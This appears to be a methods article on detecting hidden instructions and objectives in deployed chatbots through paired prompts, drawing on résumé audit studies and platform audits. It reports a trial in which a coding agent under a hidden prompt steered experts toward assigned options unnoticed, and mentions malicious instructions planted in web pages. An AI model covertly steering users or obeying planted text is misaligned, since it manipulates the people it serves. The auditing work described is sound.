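# Inferring hidden instructions and objectives in deployed AI models from unequal treatment of matched prompts

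## What can be hidden in a deployed model, and what an outsider can see

Companies that offer AI models to the public, as chatbots, help desks or coding assistants, nearly always surround the model with text and software that users never see. Much of this is routine, such as giving the model today's date and a list of the tools it can use. But a company can also use it to instruct the model to recommend the company's own products or avoid some subject. Training can build such a preference into the model itself, which leaves no text to find. Journalists, researchers and ordinary users try to infer these hidden instructions and preferences from the model's behaviour. A common method is to send the model two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a politician's name, and check whether the answers differ more than they should.

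Nearly everyone who tries to infer a deployed model's hidden instructions or objectives has only *black-box access*. They can send inputs and read outputs, but they cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine how it responds), its internal activations (the numbers it computes while answering) or its configuration. The *deployer* is the company that offers the product to users. It may have trained the model itself, or it may rent one from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

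### One question on its way through a chatbot

Suppose someone asks a travel chatbot which airline to fly to Lisbon, and the chatbot's deployer has a deal with one airline and wants that airline to do well. The deployer could act in at least seven places.

The most obvious is the *system prompt*, text that the deployer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave, usually unseen by the user. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes one that opens every conversation in the Claude apps. That prompt supplies facts such as the names of current products and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively. A deployer's instructions normally take priority over the user's. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, set out this rule for conflicts between developer and user when it was introduced in May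 2024. One of its examples was a developer who tells the model to act as a maths tutor for a ninth-grader. (A later section looks at a real set of such instructions, for WhatsApp support.) The travel deployer would need only one line, telling the model to prefer its partner when fares are close. The evidence would be a preference that appears however the user words the question and disappears when the same model runs without that line. Outsiders can sometimes run the model without the deployer's prompt. The prompt in Anthropic's apps does not apply to its API, the interface through which programmers send text to the model directly, so a researcher can ask the same question in the app and through the API.

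A published system prompt may be only part of what the model receives. Anthropic publishes one version of its core prompt, which some chats use when web search is off. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about a rule missing from the published text, Claude answered that further blocks follow the core prompt, including notes on memory, guidelines for web search and citation, and instructions for creating files. This is evidence but not proof, because it is the model's own account of its input. Willison also pointed out that the published prompts omit the *tool descriptions*, which explain what each tool does and how to call it. A deployer could write into the description of a fare-search tool that the model should list partner fares first. Because the resulting bias would depend on the tool, it should appear when the user asks for a price and fade when the user asks which airline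 loses the least luggage, provided the model can answer that without a search.

*Retrieved documents* are the web pages or company files that the software fetches and pastes in beside the question. The deployer can choose which collection to search and how to order the results, but other people can also write text that the model reads. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) lists "erroneously following malicious instructions hidden in a website" as one way a model can end up pursuing the wrong objective. So the airline could have planted the sentence that favours it without the deployer knowing. An outsider might notice that the preference appears or disappears depending on whether web search is on or which pages the answer cites.

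From here on, a *hidden instruction* is any undisclosed text of this sort that reaches the model at run time, through the system prompt, a tool description or a retrieved document. Text that nobody meant as an instruction can also steer the answer. In Artificial Wasteland's small experiment *The Same Dice*, the experimenters told forty fresh copies of one Claude model to choose a number from 1 to 100 that few of the other copies would choose. Eighteen chose 60. Each of the eighteen had looked for a source of randomness, found a session identifier in its environment and converted it to a number by hand, and all forty copies had the same identifier. Anyone who saw only one of these runs would have had no reason to question the answer.

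Some deployers also rewrite the user's request before the model gets it. The software may expand a short description or turn a question into search terms. For example, "flights to Lisbon" could become "flights to Lisbon with" the name of the deployer's partner. The model then gives an honest answer to a question the user did not ask. An outsider might notice details in the answer that the user never mentioned, or find that differently worded questions get unusually similar answers.

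Filters are programs separate from the model. An input filter can stop a message before it reaches the model, and an output filter can delete or replace the model's answer. If the travel deployer wanted no talk of its partner's strikes, filtering on a few words would be enough. Such crude filters tend to be recognizable by identical stock replies, answers that vanish halfway, and blocks triggered by a word regardless of its meaning. Filters leave nothing in the system prompt, so recovering the whole prompt would not reveal them.

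The deployer also decides which model answers, and can send some customers or questions to a cheaper one. The choice of model can matter more than the instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), AI agents haggled on behalf of employees over books the employees had brought to give away. *Project Swap* then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected the negotiating outcomes more. People given a weaker model may not notice. The Decoder reported on an Anthropic market experiment in which participants whose agents ran on Haiku, the weaker model, got worse prices than those whose agents ran on Opus. The Haiku group rated the fairness of its deals at 4.06 and the Opus group at 4.05. Of 28 people who had used both models in different runs, 11 preferred the run with the weaker one. Nobody could have detected the disadvantage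 from the prices without seeing what other people paid.

Finally, an objective can be hidden in the model's weights. A *trained-in objective* is a tendency that comes from training and that no text in the conversation states. If the developer had rewarded the model for recommending the partner airline, the preference should survive a change of system prompt and reappear in other products built on the same weights, and there would be no written instruction to extract. Most trained-in tendencies are less sinister than this. When Artificial Wasteland asked forty copies of the model for a number from 1 to 100, all forty answered 37, which presumably nobody at Anthropic intended.

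### Instructions, objectives and intentions

An instruction is a piece of text that somebody could in principle disclose. An objective, as used here, is a tendency in the model's behaviour towards some result, with or without an instruction. An intention belongs to a person at the deployer or developer who wanted a certain result. People who find a chatbot treating two politicians differently often confuse the three and infer a motive directly from the difference.

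Willison notes that earlier versions of Claude's system prompt contained language about Donald Trump's presidency, because the model's older knowledge would otherwise have led it to deny that Trump was president. Anthropic removed the language for version 4.7, which no longer needed it because its reliable knowledge runs to January 2026. An auditor who compared the earlier versions' answers about Trump with their answers about another politician might have found a real difference caused by a real instruction, but would have been wrong to infer a political purpose.

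OpenAI's public commitments treat instructions and objectives separately. In an account of its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI says that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. This promise covers only deliberate instructions, and it doesn't cover companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models. Under the heading "No other objectives", OpenAI also says that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. An outsider with black-box access could find a tilt in ChatGPT's answers that broke neither promise, because a tilt can arise unintentionally.

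An instruction does not always have an effect that an outsider could find. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a test in which two coding agents estimated from survey data whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Prior beliefs about immigration are a major reason why teams of human researchers get different answers to this question, so the experimenters wrote an anti-immigration belief into the agents' prompts. Both agents' average estimates went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, which is not a detectable change. Some of the agents' methodological choices did shift, but in different directions from those of human researchers with the same belief. Someone who compared only the final estimates would have concluded that there was no instruction.

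### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

A trial that Anthropic published on 27 October 2026 suggests that even an attentive expert may not notice a slanted assistant. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of what causes what) analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their task was to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms of a fictional cooperative, and then recommend whether to roll it out or end it.

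The task contained five decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists them as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two standard comparison methods to use, whether to assess all member farms or only the enrolled ones, whether to weight farms by production or equally, and what to recommend. A separate coin flip for each participant and decision determined which option the agent would favour. A hidden system prompt contained these preferences, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. The prompt also instructed the agent to stay honest, falsify nothing and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

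On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the side their agent favored 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick reports that nobody suspected the agent had been instructed to take a side. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how easily participants were swayed.

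The agent could sway participants without deceiving them, by arguing for one option and rarely explaining why a competent analyst might choose the other. On 77% of the decisions, it gave its view before the participant had taken one, and on 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When participants had already chosen a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. They had decent grounds for trusting it, since IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it.

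Experts were bad at reporting such influences long before chatbots. The Transmitter recalls a study in which researchers showed manipulated listing prices to estate agents and to students. The prices swayed both groups about equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it. User satisfaction is no better as a guide. Anthropic, in an analysis of Claude conversations, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to exchanges with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. (The users who press that button may not be typical.)

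The trial has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The agent had explicit orders to argue for a side, there was only one task, with synthetic data, and the participants knew the method but not the subject. Just under a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. The analysis plan was registered only after 17 participants had started. The lean's effect on the final recommendation was 17 percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069), although in an exploratory analysis the leans on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, against 61% for always guessing the more common one. Nobody had warned the participants to look for a slant, and people who are looking may do better. The trial shows that competent people can work with a slanted agent for an hour without noticing the slant, but the 86% is not an estimate of how often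 users of real products follow hidden instructions, let alone how often deployers write them.

The researchers could see what none of the participants saw because they had two groups to compare. Let *a* be the share of analysts who chose option A when their agent leaned towards A, and *b* the share who chose A when it leaned towards B. The effect of the lean is *a* − *b*, which Herdağdelen and colleagues put at 72 percentage points. (This is equivalent to the 86% figure, because with groups of equal size the rate of following the agent is (1 + *a* − *b*)/2, and a gap of 0.72 gives 0.86.) An analyst in one session contributes to *a* or to *b* and never sees the other. Knowing that an agent pressed for yield per hectare is not much use without knowing what it would have pressed for otherwise. Agents can favour some options even without an assigned lean, and in runs with no lean the agent picked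 the same five options 91% of the time.

An outsider can make this comparison with *paired prompts*, which are identical except for one feature, such as a name, a party or a country. A *symmetry violation*, which a later section defines formally, is a systematic difference between the answers where a stated standard says that the model should treat both prompts alike. The outsider cannot randomize the deployer's hidden text, as the researchers could, and so varies the question instead. An analyst in the trial might have opened two sets of fresh sessions with the same data, announcing a plan to measure yield per hectare in one set and yield per unit of cost in the other. If the agent kept approving the first plan and arguing against the second, the analyst would have found the lean, but would not yet know whether it came from a system prompt or from the agent's default behavior.

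## What earlier audits of employers and online platforms teach

Like chatbot auditors, economists who suspected that employers and landlords treated Black and white applicants differently could not see how the decisions were made. Wage and employment statistics did not settle the question, because employers see things about applicants that surveys do not record. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the *audit study* to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), who developed it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Typically, two testers of different races posed as applicants with matching backgrounds, and the researchers compared how they fared.

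Two testers are never identical, though, and they usually know what the study is about. In one American study, their training began with an introduction to employment discrimination, which may have led some of them to behave in ways that produced the result they expected. Written applications, like prompts, avoid both problems. A researcher can make two applications identical except for the name, and nobody has to play the applicant.

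### Matched job applications

In the best-known study of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They sent most advertisers four résumés, a stronger pair and a weaker pair. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the gap of 3.2 percentage points. An applicant would have needed about eight more years of work experience to make up for it.

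Bertrand and Mullainathan chose first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other, according to Massachusetts birth records, and then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black by frequency but which many people do not perceive as Black. An auditor who puts two names into a prompt likewise has to check whether the model associates them with the groups the auditor intends. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that their study measured callbacks rather than hiring or wages, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that people with such distinctive names may not represent everyone of their race.

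Testing a single employer revealed very little. For 83% of the advertisements, none of the fictitious applicants got a callback. Of the 157 advertisements with unequal treatment, employers favoured the white names in 111 and the Black names in 46 (29%), the opposite of the average result. Someone who tested just one employer could therefore have concluded that employers favoured either group. Similarly, a screenshot of one pair of chatbot answers could support either conclusion.

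Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, wanted to know which firms discriminated. Four résumés per employer were far too few for that, so they aimed to send 1,000 applications to each of 108 large companies, spread over 125 entry-level jobs in different counties. Each job was to get four pairs of applications, with one Black and one white name in each pair. The pairs were to be sent a day or two apart so that the employer would be less likely to notice the experiment. They sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 jobs. The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

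Firms differed widely around that average. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants. They corrected for many comparisons (a later section explains how) and would expect at most about one of the 23 to be a false alarm. Men and women did equally well on average, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women, and these gaps varied more between firms than the racial gaps did. An auditor who averages a chatbot's answers over many topics could likewise miss a slant if the chatbot leaned left on taxes and right on immigration.

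*A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), by the same three economists, named the firms for the first time and graded 97 of them. When comparing a single pair, the method ranks one firm below the other only with at least 80% confidence, and otherwise treats them as tied. This produced only three grades for race, with an expected 3.9% of all pairs of firms in the wrong order. The racial gap in contact rates averaged 24% among firms with the worst grade and 3% among those with the best. Kline and colleagues warn readers not to take the estimates as a legal assessment.

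The grades also don't explain the gaps. A firm's gap might come from an official hiring practice or from the unconscious biases of the staff who call applicants. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps were much smaller at firms where callbacks tended to come from the same phone numbers, which suggests that centralised recruiting helps. The gaps also varied little between the outside companies that supply hiring websites, so screening software is an unlikely cause. But more than 83,000 applications showed only that certain firms treat the names differently, not whether anybody had told the staff to do so.

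### When identical applications mislead

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected that audits can mislead even when the résumés are perfectly matched, because of what the résumés leave out. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman 1998) concludes that audits can find discrimination where there is none and miss it where it exists.

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, explains the objection with a simple model. An employer calls an applicant back if *βX* + *U* + *γR* > *c*. Here *X* is the quality visible on the résumé and *β* is the weight it carries. *U* is everything about the applicant's productivity that the résumé does not show, *R* is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one, and *c* is the employer's standard. Discrimination against Black applicants means that *γ* is negative. Suppose that *U* follows a bell curve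 centred on zero in both groups, but that its standard deviation, *s*, may differ between them. The chance of a callback is then

Φ((*βX* + *γR* − *c*) / *s*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

Suppose an employer does not discriminate, so *γ* = 0, and let *β* = 1 and *c* = 0. Let *s* be 1.5 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants, as in Neumark's simulations. If the researcher sends weak résumés with *X* = −1, the formula gives a callback rate of 25% for white applicants and 16% for Black applicants. With strong résumés, *X* = 1, the rates are 75% and 84%. The same unbiased employer seems to discriminate against Black applicants in the first study and against white applicants in the second. This happens because a weak applicant gets a call only if the unseen part is unusually good, and a strong applicant misses out only if it is unusually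 bad. Both are more common among white applicants, whose unseen part varies more.

Neumark's reply is to vary the applicants' qualifications on purpose. In the formula, an improvement in *X* has less effect when *s* is large. Comparing how much better résumés help each group therefore gives the ratio of the standard deviations, which lets the researcher estimate *γ* separately. This works only if employers give a qualification the same weight for both groups. An employer who discounted honours only for Black applicants would violate this assumption. A study that varies several qualifications can partly test it.

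Bertrand and Mullainathan had used both stronger and weaker résumés, so their data suited Neumark's correction. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. When Neumark applied the correction to the full sample, the estimated part of the gap due to discrimination itself rose from 3 percentage points to between 7 and 9. The original finding was not an artefact, but the larger figure is far from certain because the difference in variability was not statistically significant.

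The results of other studies were less robust. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, re-analysed all ten studies they could find with suitable data on race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The housing results held up, but just over half of the labour-market estimates fell to nearly zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. The objection is therefore a serious one, and most matched-application studies did not collect the data needed to answer it.

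A chatbot that refuses risky requests could show a similar pattern. Its risk estimates might be more erratic for one politician than for another, perhaps because its training data contain less about that person. It would then refuse more of the mild requests about the lesser-known politician, because more of the estimates would exceed its threshold for refusal, and fewer of the flagrant ones, because more would fall below it. This could happen without anyone instructing the model to favour either politician. An auditor can avoid mistaking this pattern for favouritism by testing requests of varying severity, since a gap that reverses as the requests get riskier suggests a difference in variability more than favouritism.

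### From employers to platforms

Computer systems could discriminate too, sometimes because their owners wanted them to. Sandvig and colleagues describe SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, which travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, so a group at American manipulated the ranking to favour the company's own flights, and called this "screen science". After agents and competitors noticed, American's president told Congress that the company had built the system in order to give its own flights preferential display. In 1984 US regulators required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

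Google, by contrast, had said publicly that it would never use hard-coded rules to put its own services first. In 2010 the researcher Edelman found what looked like such rules, which always put Google Health at the top for health-related searches. Google stopped the practice after some publicity. People looking up a symptom had little reason to complain, because Google's page may have served them as well as any other.

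Researchers usually audit employers to measure how common discrimination is across a market, but an audit of a search engine examines one company, which has good reason to resist. Sandvig and colleagues describe five ways to conduct such an audit.

A *code audit* means reading the program. Companies rarely allow this, and the code may not be much help, since a program's behaviour also depends on its data. Reddit published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is reading the system prompt, which may not be much help either. The anti-immigration belief in the coding agents' prompts, described earlier, hardly changed the agents' estimates.

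A *noninvasive user audit* relies on surveys, or on users who agree to share their searches and results. It does not disturb the platform, but without random assignment, a worse result for one group could have many causes. Users' memories are also unreliable, and the analysts in Anthropic's trial would have been poor sources of information about their own agent's slant.

In a *scraping audit*, a script sends many requests and records the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used one to find 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix, and keyword tests of Chinese platforms have used similar methods. Scraping suits public information, but by itself it includes no randomised comparison. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists API audits as a separate method in its guide for regulators. The distinction matters for chatbots because the app and the API may not have the same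 system prompt.

A *sock puppet audit*, the design closest to the résumé studies, uses programs that pose as users. The researcher can randomly assign each invented user's traits, such as age, income or illness, including ones that real people would be reluctant to discuss. But the invented users put false data into the system, possibly enough to change its behaviour. A *crowdsourced audit* replaces the programs with paid or volunteer testers. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design, partly because hiring testers seemed legally safer than using programs that pose as people.

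### Separating Facebook's part from the advertiser's

When HUD sued Facebook over discriminatory advertising, Facebook replied that HUD had no evidence that Facebook's ad delivery systems played a role. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on their own ads and found such evidence, which they report in *Discrimination through optimization*.

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an ad, a budget and a target audience. Facebook then decides who in that audience sees the ad by running auctions that take into account both the bid and Facebook's own estimate of the ad's relevance. If mostly men see a job ad, the cause could be the advertiser's targeting, competition from other advertisers or Facebook's estimate of relevance.

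Ali and colleagues removed the effect of the advertiser's targeting by giving all the ads in a comparison equivalent audiences, such as all adult users in the US or people matched to randomly generated phone numbers. They also ran the ads at the same time, because different people are online at different hours. To measure the effect of competition, they kept the ad the same and varied only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw the ad at very low budgets and under 45% at high budgets. This fits an earlier hypothesis that women are more expensive to reach, so low-budget ads lose the auctions for them.

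Ali and colleagues next kept the target audience and the bidding the same and changed the ad's content. An ad about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was over 80% male, and one about cosmetics an audience that was over 90% female. But users might have caused this by clicking on ads they liked, which would lead the software to show those ads to similar people. To test this, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a blank white square but the file still contained the picture. The ads still reached significantly different audiences. Users' reactions could not explain this, because they could not see any difference between the pictures, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the pictures automatically.

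Race was harder to measure because Facebook reports an ad's audience by gender and region but not by race. Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, so that the region indicated the race. They then swapped the regions in a second audience to check for effects of the places themselves. About a tenth of the deliveries fell outside these regions, so race could not be inferred for them. In the most extreme cases, with identical targeting, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black.

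The experiment shows that the platform contributed to the skew, but not that anyone at Facebook wanted cashier ads to go to women, since software that predicts who will click can produce such a result by itself. The transparent pictures are the technique most worth borrowing, because they changed something that only one component of the system could detect. For example, if a chatbot blocks a question that contains a certain word but answers when the user misspells it, a keyword filter is a more likely cause than an instruction, since the model would have recognized the misspelled word.

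### What carries over to language models

Randomised matched inputs can be used directly on chatbots, and more easily than on employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan needed about ten months to send their résumés, while a script can send as many prompts in a day or so. Audits of employers also waste the time of innocent people, which Sandvig and colleagues consider a real ethical problem. And a chatbot that gets each prompt in a fresh session, with no memory of the others, can't compare them the way an employer can compare four résumés.

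Auditors of language models also need repeated trials, but for a different purpose. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the auditor has to send each prompt several times to learn how much of a difference in answers is due to chance. The auditor still needs to ask different questions. Kline and colleagues spread their applications over up to 125 jobs per firm so that they would not mistake one manager's habits for company policy, and repeating one pair of prompts a thousand times would be like sending a thousand applications to one manager.

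Outcomes are much harder to score for a chatbot than for an employer. An employer either calls an applicant or doesn't, but a chatbot writes several paragraphs, and someone has to judge whether its answer about one politician is warmer than its answer about the other. If the scorers know which politician each answer concerns and what the auditor expects to find, they reintroduce the bias that employer audits removed by using written applications. Hiding the names from the scorers helps, as long as the rest of the answer doesn't reveal who the politician is.

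Chatbots can also change during the audit. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) note in *Auditing Algorithms* that algorithmically selected content is hard to study because it keeps changing. Employers seem to change less. Kline and colleagues ran their experiment in five waves from October 2019 to April 2021, with a break for the pandemic, and could not detect a change in the racial gap between waves. But a chatbot's deployer can rewrite the system prompt or switch to another model without telling anyone. If an auditor sends all the prompts about one politician on Monday and all those about another on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could look like political bias. Auditors can avoid this by running both sides of the comparison at the same time, as Ali and colleagues did to control for time of day.

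Some chatbots store facts from earlier conversations, which makes them harder to audit. An auditor who has asked two hundred questions about politicians may get answers tailored to someone who often asks about them. Using new accounts with memory switched off avoids this, but the findings then apply only to such accounts, and the auditor would miss an instruction to treat long-standing customers differently. Volunteers can test for such an instruction with their own accounts, provided the auditor randomly chooses which prompt in each matched pair a volunteer sends.

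## Building pairs that ought to be treated alike

Larkmoor, a fictional broadband company, has a support chatbot that normally tells customers with an unresolved complaint that they can go to the telecoms regulator. Some customers suspect that it stops doing so once they mention a lawyer, perhaps because Larkmoor's system prompt tells it not to name the regulator when a dispute looks serious. An auditor who can't see the system prompt could begin with two messages:

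- "My broadband was down for three weeks and you still charged me the full price. I've talked to my sister about it. What can I do if you won't refund me?"
- "My broadband was down for three weeks and you still charged me the full price. I've talked to my lawyer about it. What can I do if you won't refund me?"

The auditor also needs a reason to expect the same treatment for both prompts. In this example, Larkmoor promises in its published complaints policy to tell every customer with an unresolved complaint how to contact the regulator. The policy makes no exception for customers with lawyers, so a chatbot that omits this information only for them breaks Larkmoor's own policy.

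### Measuring unequal treatment

Call the first message *x*, and let *s* be the swap that replaces "sister" with "lawyer", so that *s*(*x*) is the second message. The chatbot *f* turns a message into an answer, and a scoring rule *g* turns the answer into a number. Here *g* is 1 if the answer names the regulator and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the symmetry violation is

*D* = E[*g*(*f*(*x*)) − *g*(*f*(*s*(*x*)))],

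where E is the average over repeated answers and over differently worded versions of the message. Suppose the chatbot names the regulator in 80% of its answers to customers with sisters and 30% of its answers to customers with lawyers. Then *D* is 0.5.

That looks damning, but it says little about Larkmoor's instructions. Any model might assume that someone with a lawyer already knows about the regulator. The auditor can check this by sending the same messages to a *reference model*, ideally the same model without Larkmoor's system prompt. If the reference model names the regulator in 80% and 65% of its answers, its own *D* is 0.15, and the corrected figure is

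*D*(deployed model) − *D*(reference model) = 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35.

Economists call this a difference in differences. A second correction uses the deployed chatbot alone and compares the suspicious swap with one that no plausible instruction concerns. This is a *placebo pair*:

- "My broadband was down for three weeks and you still charged me the full price. I've talked to my sister about it. What can I do if you won't refund me?"
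- "My broadband was down for three weeks and you still charged me the full price. I've talked to my neighbour about it. What can I do if you won't refund me?"

If changing "sister" to "neighbour" moved the rate by 40 percentage points, the 50 points for "lawyer" would no longer be much of a finding.

Correcting against the reference model can also hide a real problem. If the chatbot's reluctance came from training, the same model without the system prompt would share it, and the corrected figure would be close to zero even though the chatbot still wasn't telling customers with lawyers about the regulator. The auditor should therefore report both *D*, which describes what happens to customers, and the corrected figure, which describes how far the deployed chatbot departs from the reference.

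*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) gave seven downloadable models descriptions of possible war crimes and other violations of international law, each in two versions with the aggressor and the victim swapped. In one version of a scenario, Russian forces bomb an apartment building in a made-up town called Eastville and kill 106 civilians from Ukraine. In the other, Ukrainian forces kill 106 civilians from Russia, and the town is still called Eastville. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated how differently the two answers treated the countries, on a scale from 0 to 15.

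In a sample of the scenarios about countries in conflict or political tension, the average rating was 3.78. When Abboud and colleagues kept the countries the same and reworded only the first line of the prompt, the average was still 2.54, so about two thirds of the apparent bias did not come from the countries. A rating like this can't fall below zero, so accidental differences between answers raise the average. With Larkmoor's yes-or-no score, they would tend to cancel out, and the placebo pairs would mainly show how far *D* can stray from zero because of such differences alone.

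Abboud and colleagues also used two kinds of placebo pair: fictional countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, and real neighbours with no recent conflict, such as Spain and Portugal. All seven models treated the contested pairs less evenly than the placebo pairs, by between 0.50 and 2.11 points. Subtracting the placebo scores changed the ranking of the models. GPT-OSS-20B had a worse raw score than Qwen3.5-397B (4.53 against 4.16), but it also treated the placebo pairs less evenly, so its gap after the subtraction was only 0.78, against 1.73 for the Qwen model.

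Even placebo pairs can produce lopsided ratings. Of the ratings that favoured one side of the fictional pair Aurelia and Ferrum, 76% favoured Aurelia, perhaps because of what the invented names suggest. An auditor should use several placebo pairs so that the baseline doesn't depend on one unlucky choice.

Giving the same pairs to several models also shows which results are specific to particular models. The two Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, were much less even-handed in scenarios involving China than in other contested scenarios, by 1.63 and 2.43 points. For the other five models, including the Chinese MiniMax-M2.7, the difference was at most 0.55 points. Abboud and colleagues used no system prompt, so the Qwen result must come from the models' training, but this doesn't mean that anyone at Alibaba intended it.

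### When the two sides really differ

The most serious objection to such tests is that equal treatment can be the wrong standard. If only one of two politicians has been convicted of fraud, a chatbot makes no mistake by mentioning fraud only in that politician's biography. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that models focused on factual accuracy can appear biased when the facts on a contested issue favor one side. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), goes further and calls true political neutrality impossible, although developers can approximate it.

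Abboud and colleagues found this problem in their own results. A model that knows how two countries actually relate may find one version of a scenario plausible and the other absurd. In 22.3% of the contested pairs, Qwen3.5-122B disputed the premise of only one version, for example by objecting that the events had not happened or that one of the countries was not a state. When Abboud and colleagues told the models to assume that all the stated facts were accurate, Qwen3.5-122B's unevenness score fell by about 1.1 points from 4.96, while the scores of four of the seven models hardly changed. Part of Qwen3.5-122B's apparent favouritism was therefore a dispute about facts. But as Abboud and colleagues point out, someone who asks about one version still gets a different analysis from someone who asks about the other.

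An auditor can reduce the problem by putting the relevant facts into both prompts, as Abboud and colleagues did, or by choosing tasks for which the facts matter less. A chatbot can reasonably say that the evidence favours one side of a dispute and still write an equally competent essay for each side. Reference models help too, because they have mostly learned the same facts. The auditor still has to judge which differences should matter, and it's best to base that judgement on a promise the deployer has made. If one of Larkmoor's customers has a lawyer, the chatbot could sensibly suggest asking the lawyer for advice, but under Larkmoor's own policy it should still name the regulator.

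### What to swap

Countries in an invented scenario are fairly easy to swap, as are airlines in a question about flights. People and political ideas are harder because they rarely have exact counterparts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, including Obama and Reagan, socialism and capitalism, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. Obama and Reagan differ in more than party. For example, only Obama is alive, and a model may be more careful about living people. Using many pairs helps with this problem as long as the irrelevant differences don't consistently favor one side.

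With more than two parties, a single swap can't compare them all. *Polistemics* (2026) scores how well models handle information about several German parties and reports the gap between the best and worst scores. The average gap was 4.7 percentage points for the GPT model, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. In the most extreme case, when relevant information was missing, Qwen's score for Die Linke was 28 points below its scores for the other parties. These gaps came mostly from how the models handled uncertainty and how faithful they were to their material, and very little from the scores for impartiality. So a party can score lower because a model makes more mistakes about it. The gap between best and worst also tends to grow with the number of parties, even by chance, so a fair placebo test would include the same number of names.

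To test a suspected trigger word, the auditor writes pairs of prompts that differ only in that word. Larkmoor's chatbot might react to "lawyer" but not to "solicitor" or "legal advice", so the audit should include all three. It should also include "accountant", because if the chatbot also stops mentioning the regulator to customers who say they have an accountant, it may be reacting to a sign of money or education rather than to a legal threat.

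### Varying the wording

An audit's result can depend heavily on how its prompts are phrased. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages for, against and neutral on 14 political topics in 16 languages, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. About 88% of the variation was between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. That proportion stayed the same when the researchers turned off the models' random choice of words, which suggests that the wording of the prompts was responsible. Replacing a word such as "about" with a near-synonym such as "regarding" moved the neutral point nearly twice as far as switching models (0.163 against 0.085 on their scale). Changing the language moved it further still, by 0.284, so the results of an audit in English may not apply to a company's Greek-speaking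 customers.

Their method of building prompts is easy to copy. Amayuelas and colleagues wrote five sentence frames, five aspects of each topic and five words for each stance, which gave 125 possible prompts per topic and stance, and drew ten at random. For Larkmoor, the auditor could combine five complaints, five ways of asking for help and five ways of bringing in another person. It's important to choose the wording first and then make the sister, neighbour and lawyer versions from it, so that any odd phrase appears on both sides of the comparison. One of the other pairs might be:

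- "You billed me twice in March and nobody answers my emails. My flatmate thinks I should complain to someone outside the company. Who would that be?"
- "You billed me twice in March and nobody answers my emails. My lawyer thinks I should complain to someone outside the company. Who would that be?"

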